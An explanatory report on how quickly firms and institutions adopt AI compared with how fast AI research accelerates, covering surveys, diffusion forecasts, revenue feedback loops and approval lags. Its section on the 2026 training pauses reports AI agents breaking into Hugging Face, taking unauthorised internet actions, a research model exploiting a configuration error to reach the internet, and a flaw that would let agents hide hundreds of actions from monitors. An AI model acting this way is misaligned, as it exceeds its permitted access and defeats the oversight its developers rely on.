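To support the second premise, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish making a product available from its diffusion. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. They say two months is too short for people to even begin adapting their work to a new tool. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of business use of ChatGPT, similarly concludes that "adoption is only the beginning of deployment".

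Adoption can be fast when it doesn't require an organisation to change. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that 80% of students at an elite college had adopted AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. The study attributes this speed partly to students being able to use AI for free, on devices they already had, without any organisation being restructured. Students can change how they write essays without asking anyone, whereas a nurse would need other people's agreement to change how her ward gives out medicines.

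New competitors might replace existing hospitals and insurers that don't change. Offsetting Behaviour calls this "Schumpeterian displacement" in the title of *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026). A new insurer could design its work around AI from the start, without having to dismantle old processes or retrain staff. Anthropic expects that a company of 100 people will increasingly be able to do the work of 1,000.

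This objection is persuasive for software and advertising, where a new firm can win customers quickly. It is weaker for insurance or medicine, where a newcomer needs a licence and has no record of safe results, and it does not apply to government ministries, because nobody can start a competing one. *How Organizations Use AI* also raises the possibility that large established firms will benefit first, because they tend to have more of the data, skills and processes that AI depends on.

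Narayanan and Kapoor add that strong competition can waste the gains from AI. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write ten times as many arguments, the court does not reach a fairer verdict. This would still be true if new law firms replaced old ones.

### How firmly safety limits bind

Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of predictive models in decisions about individuals, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because organisations struggle to predict how a more complex model will behave in every situation.

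AI Futures Project objects that this evidence comes from unusually cautious institutions and from the period before language models. It thinks the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption. A doctor can ask ChatGPT for a second opinion without her hospital buying anything, and the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024. The two figures probably come from different questions and different kinds of doctors, so neither reliably represents the whole profession. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that doctors use AI for many mundane tasks, such as transcribing notes.

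AI Futures Project is right that individuals can bypass their institution's safety checks. However, a doctor who consults a chatbot privately still sees the same patients in the same order and signs the same forms. Her advice may improve, but the hospital can't safely give her more patients based on a tool it hasn't tested. The third premise therefore applies more to an institution's formal decisions than to the advice its staff seek for themselves.

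### Can AI remove the obstacles itself?

The fourth premise matters most for forecasts. With earlier technologies, organisations had to rearrange jobs to suit the machine, but Second Thoughts suggests that AI might adapt itself to the job. A capable enough system could connect itself to a hospital's records, learn the ward's unwritten habits by asking the staff, and train them to use it. Companies already use Claude to repair the flaws that Claude finds, a small example of AI removing an obstacle that AI created.

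How much AI would speed up adoption depends on which steps take longest. Suppose a medical system takes four years to come into wide use, with two years for approval, one for integration and one for training. If AI makes integration and training five times as fast, the total falls from 4 years to 2.4. Even if AI made both instant, approval would still take two years. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and productivity, similarly argues that better AI moves organisational obstacles rather than removing them, so that more depends on which objectives and incentives an organisation chooses.

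Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI must learn from real use, which can be slow. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, taught itself superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because companies could expand their road tests only as far as safety allowed. The AI Futures Project responds that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars took so long because they learned inefficiently, and future AI may learn more efficiently.

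Even when an AI learns a skill quickly, proving that it is safe can take a long time. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so by the 3/n rule a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars are at least as safe. A car that learned to drive in an afternoon would still have to cover those miles, unless regulators accepted simulations or less serious accidents as evidence.

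The fourth premise is vulnerable because regulators could accept weaker evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the systems, and they describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction", so a forecaster has to separate the two. Governments can change laws on approval and liability, and a government that fears falling behind a rival may relax them within months. AI Futures Project expects that superintelligent AI would also help influence bureaucracies to cut red tape.

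Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improving AI to produce superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove outside obstacles. But they acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

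## How far AI has been adopted and absorbed so far

In November 2025, 78% of the American labour force worked for a firm that used AI, but only 9% of firms thought AI had affected their productivity. Other surveys from the same weeks measured how many people used AI, how often and for how long. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the US Federal Reserve, compared three of them. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries what AI had done for their firms, and asked American employees the same questions. The first four rows of the table come from Allen and the last two from Yotzov and colleagues.

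| Measure, United States, November–December 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Labour force at firms that use AI | 78% |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Workers who used it for work in the previous week | 35% |
| Workers who used it for work every day that week | 12% |
| Employees' time with AI | 1.8 hours a week, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week |
| Firms reporting any effect on productivity over three years | 9% |

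American firms appear to have nearly finished adopting AI in the table's first row and to have hardly begun in its last. Allen treats the 78% as an upper bound on the share of workers with access to AI tools at work, since a firm counts as a user even if most of its staff never open the software.

### 18% of firms or 78% of the workforce

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey found a much lower rate of AI use, about 18% of firms at the end of 2025. Every two weeks the Bureau questions a sixth of its sample of 1.2 million businesses, and about 20,000 reply. Each firm counts equally, and 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees.

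The 78% comes from a survey of senior executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. The survey weights firms by employment, so a company with 1,000 staff counts a hundred times as much as one with 10. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms, but they employ 56% of the workers and use AI the most. Allen thinks the weighting explains a considerable share of the gap.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that weighting by employment raised the Census figure for November 2025 to January 2026 from 18% to 32%. That closes less than a quarter of the gap, so the rest must have other causes.

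The surveys' different questions are one likely cause of the gap between their results. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in the last two weeks. The Atlanta survey gives executives a list of technologies, including text generation, image processing and robotics, and asks which ones their firm currently uses. A list reminds people of uses they might otherwise forget. Allen adds that executives may feel pressure to report AI use, and that about a tenth of Census respondents don't know whether their firm uses it.

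Yotzov and colleagues report that 69% of firms across four countries use AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. These figures are a poor guide to the typical firm, at least in America, where only 38% of the Atlanta sample had fewer than 50 employees. They are more useful for measuring change. In Britain, where the researchers had asked the same questions earlier, use rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% around the end of the year.

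### How the Census question changed

The Census survey is the best source on how many American firms use AI, but the Census Bureau has changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked about AI use "in producing goods or services". The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this wording was not meant to cover simple tasks such as drafting emails. The Bureau then began asking about use "in any of its business functions".

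Reported use jumped from a little under 10% in September to 17% in November, mostly because of the new wording. According to Allen, it rose by 159% among manufacturers and 47% in professional services. Manufacturers had presumably been using AI more in their offices than on their production lines.

The second change came in October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Reported use was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two with the new wording. The new wording seems to have had little effect on reported use, but two surveys are too few to rule out a larger effect hidden by growth in use.

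The Bureau asked the same question for almost eleven months between the two changes. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census figures, shows AI use rising from 17.3% of firms in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Willison averaged the six surveys up to October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% in each size group with fewer than 50.

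Kent Applied also gives separate figures for health care and social assistance, a sector that includes hospitals, doctors' offices and child care. In early October, 27.6% of businesses in the sector used AI, compared with 24.6% of all firms. Outpatient services, such as doctors' offices, were about twice as likely to use AI as nursing homes and other residential care. A dentist with three employees counts as much in these figures as a hospital group with 30,000, so they show that health care businesses are willing to try AI, but not how much hospitals use it on their wards. The survey covers only businesses, so it can't show how much government departments use AI.

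### How much people use it

The survey of workers in Allen's note counts anyone who uses generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) for their job. Only about three in ten of them used it every day in the week before the survey. Another national survey, from December 2025, found a similar share, 33%. Daily use had grown by about a third in a year, roughly as fast as use of any kind, so the growth included daily as well as occasional use.

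Executives spend little time using AI themselves. In the four countries Yotzov and colleagues studied, 28% didn't use it in a typical week, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for longer. The researchers estimated an average of 1.5 hours a week by assigning a number of hours to each band. In Britain the average rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year.

Records from OpenAI's business customers show much faster growth. *How Organizations Use AI*, a study by OpenAI staff and academic collaborators, measured how many tokens of text ChatGPT Enterprise produced for organisations. The number grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew nearly fourfold among organisations that were already customers in June 2025, so they accounted for about half of the increase.

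Tokens are a poor measure of how much work people do with AI, because a model that writes longer answers produces more tokens even if nobody changes how they work. Token growth also sped up in early 2026 among old and new customers at the same time. If the cause were each organisation gradually learning to use the product, growth should have sped up earlier among older customers. A common cause, such as better models, explains the timing more easily.

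The same study shows that access to AI can be a poor guide to how much people use it. Larger listed American companies were more likely than smaller ones to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, but they used it less per employee. The 78% figure is weighted by employment, so these companies influence it most, although many of their staff may hardly use AI. Within companies, early-career workers who used ChatGPT sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user, while managers and executives sent fewer than average.

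### Redesigned work

No large survey directly measures how far firms have reorganised their work around AI. The closest evidence comes from extra questions the Census Bureau asked firms between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10% of those asked, and they may differ from those that did not respond.

Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Sales and marketing was the most common (52%), followed by strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Firms were least likely to use AI in production, distribution and sourcing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with existing tasks. Of the firms that had replaced some tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

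A firm could reorganise its whole sales department around AI and still count as using it in one function, so these figures don't prove that firms have changed little. But a typical firm that uses AI to help with writing in two departments has probably not had to redesign much.

Small businesses show a similar gap between using AI and integrating it. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for American small businesses in August 2026. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, up from 56% in 2024, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. The Census figures for small firms are about a quarter of that 86%. People who sign up for a business course are probably keener than most to try new tools, and those who use AI may have been more willing to answer the survey.

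Many of these owners seem to use AI often but in simple ways. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026), 63% of those who used AI did so daily, but only 18% used agents. Nearly three-quarters used free tools or spent less than $100 a month. Use was also spreading beyond marketing, and the share using AI for financial analysis and planning rose from 18% to 42% in two years. Owners decide for themselves what "fully integrated" means, so the 15% figure is a rough guide at best.

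### Output

Across the four countries, 89% of executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected their firm's productivity (sales per employee) over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. The researchers estimated an average productivity gain of 0.29%, counting a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%.

Gains are much larger in experiments. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which AI made people 20% to 60% more productive in controlled trials and 15% to 30% more productive in real workplaces. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, so the gains may not carry over to the rest of people's jobs.

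Most of the drop from a 30% gain while using AI to the 0.29% average gain that executives reported occurs because people don't use AI for most of their work. If an employee works with AI for 1.8 hours a week and produces 15% to 30% more in that time, she gains the equivalent of 16 to 32 minutes of work, or 0.7% to 1.4% of a 40-hour week. This is still two to five times the average that executives reported, so some of the gain may be getting lost between the employee and the firm's sales.

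The executives may also have missed many small gains. Sales per employee change by more than 0.7% for other reasons, so an executive whose firm had become 0.7% more productive would probably not notice and would answer that AI had made no difference. Their answers are therefore good evidence against large gains at most firms but weak evidence against gains of around 1%. Firms still reorganising, in the early part of a productivity J-curve, would also show little gain.

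A small average effect can also hide changes for particular groups. Yotzov and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of payroll data in which employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. That could happen without much change in a typical firm's total staff. By contrast, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report effects of less than 1% on workers in Denmark.

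On average, executives predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, about five times the gain they report so far, and cut employment by 0.7%. American employees expect it to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%. Executives in these surveys have been good at predicting their own sales and staff numbers a year ahead, but nobody has tested whether they can predict the effects of a new technology over three years.

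### Software as a test case

Software is one of the likelier places outside the AI laboratories for AI to produce large gains quickly, because developers adopted AI early and can check much of its work by running the code. Software development also leaves detailed public records, so researchers can compare how much code AI writes with any increase in developers' output.

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written functions (self-contained blocks of code) and applied it to contributions to Python projects on GitHub. By December 2024, AI wrote about 30% of the functions contributed by American developers. They compared the same developers over time and estimated that this much AI use raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by only 2.4%.

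Those data predate the coding agents of 2026, so the 2.4% is not a current estimate. It was probably too low even then, because the program sometimes mistook human code for AI code, which would tend to shrink the measured effect. One field experiment found that AI raised commits by 13.6%. Both figures are well below what someone might expect from AI's 30% share, so some of the code that AI wrote must have replaced code that developers would otherwise have written themselves.

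More recent work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. If both figures describe the same projects, each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code may improve each release, in which case counting releases understates the gain. Some may also be waiting for review. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers whose output doubled while human review came under strain, much as it did at Anthropic.

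Software also offers one of the few fair comparisons with an earlier technology. The survey figures on AI use have no historical match, because no one ran similar surveys on electricity in the 1880s. But AI's share of Python functions, like electric motors' share of factory power, measures how much of an industry's work the technology does. AI's share rose from zero in 2020 to about 30% in 2024, while electric motors took about 26 years from their first use in a factory to reach 25%. The comparison still favors AI, because its figure covers only Python projects on GitHub, a small part of one industry, while the figure for motors covers all American manufacturing.

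### When will half of firms use AI?

New technologies often spread along a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off at a ceiling. If the ceiling is 100% of firms, the ratio of firms that use AI to firms that don't grows by a constant percentage each month.

Suppose the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to August 2026. The odds that a firm uses AI would then have risen 28%, from 0.22 (18/82) to 0.28 (22/78). If the odds kept growing at that rate, they would reach 1, the point at which half of firms use AI, after about five more eight-month periods. That is 40 months, or around the end of 2029.

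For a lower ceiling, the calculation divides the share of firms using AI by the ceiling minus that share. The table applies this method to the Census figures that Kent Applied compiled.

| Census figures used | Ceiling | Use passes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 18% to 22%, in the eight months to August 2026 | 100% | December 2029 |
| The same period without rounding, 17.8% to 22.4% | 100% | June 2029 |
| 17.3% to 24.6%, November 2025 to October 2026 | 100% | December 2028 |
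| As above | 80% | March 2029 |
| As above | 60% | December 2029 |
| First half only, 17.3% to 19.5%, to early May 2026 | 100% | October 2030 |
| Second half only, 19.5% to 24.6%, from early May 2026 | 100% | May 2028 |

The estimated date when use crosses 50% depends more on which months of data are used than on the assumed ceiling. Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 60% delays the crossing by a year, but estimates from the two halves of the same eleven months differ by almost two and a half years. Rounding alone moves the date by six months. If the ceiling is below 50%, use never reaches 50%, and the data can't rule this out because curves with different ceilings look much alike at the start.

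Some of the variation is noise, because each survey goes to a different sixth of the sample. An average of six surveys includes every group once. Comparing the average of the first six surveys with that of the last six before the wording changed in October gives a crossing in February 2029, the best single estimate from these data. A straight line through the first and last surveys gives October 2029, so the forecast doesn't depend heavily on assuming a logistic curve.

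A year earlier, the same survey had seemed to show adoption stalling. Willison recalls a September 2025 chart by the investment company Apollo Global Management that showed AI use among the largest firms slipping from about 14% to 12% over the summer. With the broader question, use among these firms rose from around 30% in February 2026 to around 40% in October.

Firms' plans suggest that AI use will grow steadily in the short run. In the winter of 2025–26, firms expected the share using AI to reach 22% within six months, and it averaged 21.1% from mid-May to late July. Their expectations were less accurate in 2023, when TechInformed reports that they expected the share to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%.

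Large firms would pass 50% much sooner, around spring 2027 if their adoption follows the same kind of curve. But a firm counts as a user if it used AI for anything in the previous two weeks, and writing or editing was by far the most common task reported in the extra Census questions. So half of firms could be using AI by early 2029 while many of them still organise their work much as they did before.

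## How the two speeds act on each other

The estimate that half of American firms will use AI by early 2029 comes from extending an adoption curve, without accounting for how good AI will be by then. Most calculations of how strongly AI speeds up AI research leave out the effect of adoption, because they hold computing power fixed and omit the customers who help pay for it.

### Customers' money and data

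A hospital that pays for a language model gives the developer money for chips. More chips let the developer train a better model, which may attract more customers. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop. They think it is clearly operating inside AI companies already, and that it could speed up AI progress even without much effect on the wider economy.

Using AI can also produce training data. When a doctor corrects a letter drafted by AI, her correction shows what a good letter looks like, and the developer could train on it if the hospital agreed. A hospital worried about privacy may refuse, so wide use doesn't guarantee much new data.

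Widespread use of AI doesn't guarantee AI companies much revenue. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments that asked people how much they would want to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers imply that users gain far more from chatbots than AI companies earn from them. In the short run, more customers can slow research, because a chip that is serving customers can't run experiments. The lab benefits only once it has used the revenue to buy more chips.

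### Adding money to the feedback condition

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these loops across a whole economy. Research in one sector raises productivity in others. For example, better AI helps engineers design better chips, which run more AI. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes "explosive", meaning that its rate keeps rising, if the loops' combined effect outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

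Cunningham and colleagues apply this result to AI progress and reduce it to a sum:

research loop + training loop + experiment loop > 1

- The research loop is the familiar one, in which better models find better algorithms. Its strength is r × m.
- In the training loop, better models earn money that buys training compute and data, which improve the next model even if nobody finds a better algorithm.
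- In the experiment loop, the money buys experimental and inference compute, which help researchers find better algorithms.

A research loop that is too weak by itself may be strong enough when combined with the other two loops, which operate only if better models earn extra money.

Cunningham and colleagues leave measuring the full sum to future work, but their figures allow a rough estimate. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, while the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. If better models caused all of that revenue growth, each point would raise revenue by about 8%. Doubling training compute adds 4.5 points, which would raise revenue by 42%. That isn't enough to double compute again, so the training loop has a strength of about 0.5. The experiment loop has a strength of about 0.2 if r is 1 and compute has a weight of 0.45, as in Greenblatt's formula.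 METR's central figures for Anthropic imply a research loop of about 0.4.

| Share of revenue growth caused by better models | Research loop | Training loop | Experiment loop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Half | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| All | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 1.16 |

The total passes 1 only if better models cause almost four-fifths of the revenue growth. Much of the remaining growth presumably comes from institutions slowly adopting what earlier models could already do. Their spending still buys chips and speeds up progress, but it doesn't strengthen the loop, because they would have paid without a better model. Forecasters therefore need to know why customers are buying to estimate how strong the loop is.

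These numbers are too rough to show whether the real total is above or below 1. If it is above 1, AI could pay for its own acceleration, but it might still need more chips to accelerate.

### Explosive growth within six years

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. Growth accelerated until the equations broke down, with output reaching infinity within six years. No real economy can do that, so the useful result is the acceleration.

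*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, estimates that growth becomes explosive when AI does 13% of tasks in every sector, and that 8% is enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research affects the threshold about ten times as much as automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services, because ideas for better hardware have been running out more slowly.

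The simulation's six years begin once AI already does all software research, so it doesn't forecast when that will happen. Its results also depend on the assumptions that the returns to research stay near their historical values and that no physical limit stops companies from turning extra output into extra compute.

The most important assumption is that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, which means that more of one kind of work can always make up for a shortage of another. Under this assumption, if AI does 5% of a hospital's work, such as writing discharge letters, and starts doing a thousand times as much of it, the hospital's output rises by 41% even though its nurses and surgeons do no more than before. A real hospital would gain less, because it has little use for that many discharge letters.

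With a lower elasticity, the tasks left to people become bottlenecks and growth trails off. Davidson and colleagues accept that these bottlenecks matter but show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Their result therefore depends on how fast AI spreads to new tasks across the economy, and slow institutions limit that spread. Davidson and colleagues add that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach the extreme stage.

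The 5% measures something different from the 4.5% of working time that American employees spend with AI. An employee who uses AI to draft a report is still doing the task. In the model, AI does the task without her, and a company can do more of it just by running more copies of the AI.

### Investors pay before customers do

The economic loops may matter less than this suggests, because revenue doesn't fund most of AI companies' spending. Cunningham and colleagues note that the companies' budgets depend largely on what investors expect. A lab can therefore buy chips years before it earns enough from customers to pay for them, and its research can speed up while most hospitals have barely started using AI.

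This objection weakens the link between research and current uptake, but investors are still betting on future uptake. If they began to doubt that firms would ever pay enough, they could stop funding research while the models were still improving. Their expectations can change quickly. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the price fell below the initial $83 within weeks.

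Investors can't cover the gap forever. If OpenAI kept tripling its compute budget each year from $50 billion in 2026, it would spend about $4 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of American GDP. Long before then, either AI would have to earn a great deal from the rest of the economy or spending growth would have to slow. Basil Halperin, who worked on both the Davidson and Cunningham papers, describes this possibility as running "out of GDP".

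### Eighteen months behind

Faster research has two opposite effects on uptake. Better models may be easier to install, but they also go out of date sooner.

Suppose a hospital picks the best model available and takes 18 months to approve and deploy it. If time horizons double every seven months, the best model by then will have a time horizon about 6 times as long as that of the hospital's model. If they double every four months, it will be about 23 times as long. The table shows how far behind the hospital would be at different stages if it starts approving a replacement on the day it deploys the first model.

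| Frontier horizon as a multiple of the hospital's | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Day of deployment | 6 | 23 |
| Just before the replacement, 18 months later | 35 | 512 |
| Day of deployment, if approval takes only 9 months | 2.4 | 4.8 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. A hospital that chose it then would deploy it in August 2027, when the frontier would be at about 71 hours (nine working days) on the slower trend or 272 hours (almost seven working weeks) on the faster one. METR can't yet measure such long horizons reliably, so these figures are only extrapolations.

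The hospital loses less than you would expect from the multiples. A model that can work alone for seven weeks may write a discharge letter no better than one that can work for 12 hours. As long as the delay stays at 18 months, the hospital's models also improve as fast as everyone else's, only later.

The gap is more dangerous when an attacker has the newer model. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace with each other in cybersecurity, where both are largely digital. They are more worried about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

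To stay only 6 times behind when the doubling time falls from seven months to four, the hospital would have to cut its approval time from 18 months to about 10. It could save some time by keeping its test cases and rerunning them on each new version.

Rapid progress can also be a reason to wait. Suppose connecting a model would cost the hospital $2 million and save it $1 million a year, but connecting next year's model will cost only $500,000. By waiting a year, the hospital gives up $1 million in savings but avoids $1.5 million in costs. If it faces the same tradeoff the following year, it will wait again. Forecasters who assume that better models always speed up adoption miss this effect.

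### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Laboratories adopt new models fastest because they can use them immediately on research they know well. Chan and colleagues add that automating this research gives a company a major advantage over its competitors.

A laboratory can also use a model without selling it. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied partly on three models the company had not released, and UNN reports that Anthropic recently suspended public releases of new frontier models. During such a suspension, research can accelerate without any unusual change in surveys of firms, because institutions such as hospitals can't buy the new models and their use of AI barely changes.

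The faster research moves, the more progress a suspended release hides. If time horizons double every four months, a model held back for three months has a time horizon about 1.7 times as long as the public model's. In Chan and colleagues' scenario of tenfold acceleration, a three-month delay would hide two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Institutions would have to deal with all of it at once when the laboratory released its best model.

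A laboratory that keeps its best model secret for a long time gives up revenue from it, and its customers may move to a rival. But a company with patient enough investors could keep going for some time, and outsiders might not notice. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must measure.

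### Data centres, power and regulation

Institutions can slow AI research as well as use its results. Cunningham and colleagues cite reporting by The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Companies cancelled projects worth $85 billion in three years.

The effect on research appears small so far. The $85 billion is less than twice what OpenAI alone committed to compute in 2026, and a company that loses one site can look for another. Davidson and colleagues report that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. But a project cancelled in 2026 would have supplied compute only in later years, so today's totals don't include the full effect.

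Electricity may be harder to get than permission to build. A laboratory can improve its software within days, while power plants and chip factories take years to build. If shortages meant that 1% more revenue bought only 0.5% more compute, the training and experiment loops would be half as strong. Even if better models caused all the revenue growth, the total in the earlier table would fall from 1.16 to 0.79.

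Rules about the use of AI can slow AI research even if they never mention research. Cunningham and colleagues argue that, as long as progress still depends on compute, small obstacles to deploying models reduce revenue growth and leave less money for larger models. They have also given more weight to political barriers since the Trump administration, which had taken a hands-off approach to AI, reacted to Claude Mythos.

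### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have also paused some of their own work. OpenAI paused part of its training in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused some of its reinforcement learning because its agents had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails.

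In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed them.

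The agents probably helped OpenAI finish its security work so quickly, but outsiders can't tell how complete the work was. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations have not verified the fixes.

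On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. This latest delay did not follow an incident. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Anthropic had probably already disclosed the same delay to investors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes a pause of more than a month for similar reasons, and a warning that such pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors.

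| Company | What it stopped | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October, with internet access blocked |
| Anthropic | Pretraining its next model | Delayed until January, or later if safety work falls short |
| Anthropic | Releasing new frontier models to the public | Suspended |
| Anthropic | Using a new frontier model to build its successors | Allowed only after a 14-day wait |

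Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a hospital, six weeks is only about a thirteenth of an 18-month approval. The delay also slows the whole field much less than it slows Anthropic. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 Astra in November while Anthropic was waiting.

The 14-day rule could matter more if research accelerates. UNN reports that Amodei wants to stop a new model from being used immediately to develop the next one, though he says that models can't yet build their successors without people. If a new generation takes four months, 14 days adds at most 12% to the cycle, and probably less, because the older model can keep working in the meantime. If a generation took one month, the wait could lengthen the cycle by almost half.

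A fixed wait also limits how many generations can build on one another in a year. With a 14-day wait, the limit is 26. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei has recommended, it would be four to six. A hospital that needs 18 months to approve a model could fall at most nine generations behind under the longer waits, compared with 39 under the 14-day rule.

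## How forecasts are made and how they have fared

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project forecast that AI would probably be able to replace AI companies' human researchers sometime in 2027. They made the forecast on 10 November 2026, three weeks before Anthropic delayed its next model, and assumed that nobody would deliberately slow down by much. In June of that year, an expert panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050. The two groups used different methods and forecast different events.

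Most forecasters extend a trend, simulate the research process, ask experts or compare AI with past technologies.

### Extending a trend

To extend a trend, a forecaster needs a starting value, a growth rate and a target. Chan and colleagues report that, in some tentative extrapolations, AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations start from METR's time horizon, which at first doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024.

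The forecast depends most on how fast the time horizon grows. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and that would have to double 5.4 times to reach three months of full-time work, which is about 500 hours.

| Doubling time | Horizon reaches 500 hours |
|---|---|
| 3 months | June 2027 |
| 4 months | December 2027 |
| 7 months | April 2029 |

Mid-2028 is therefore a cautious date if the recent trend continues, and too early if the old one returns.

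Trends can also mislead when test tasks differ from real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's horizons with AI companies' records of their own work. METR's chart shows an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. On real tasks, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that horizons inferred from ECI scores are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's.

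The gap between time horizons on benchmarks and on real work depends on the success rate chosen. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours in October, so their 50% horizon was probably around two hours. A constant gap would only delay the forecast. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap adds about 20 months. Naam's more serious objection is that the gap grew between June and October, which would mean the benchmark trend overstates how fast agents are improving at real work, as well as how capable they are at it.

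### Cotra's extrapolation

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled led to a much more dramatic forecast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, first worked out how much faster the researchers must be:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside training compute. To double the overall pace, researchers must improve algorithms two to three times as fast.
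2. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in algorithms, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. To keep up the new pace, AI's uplift must keep growing, and by now it may have to be about 10 times.

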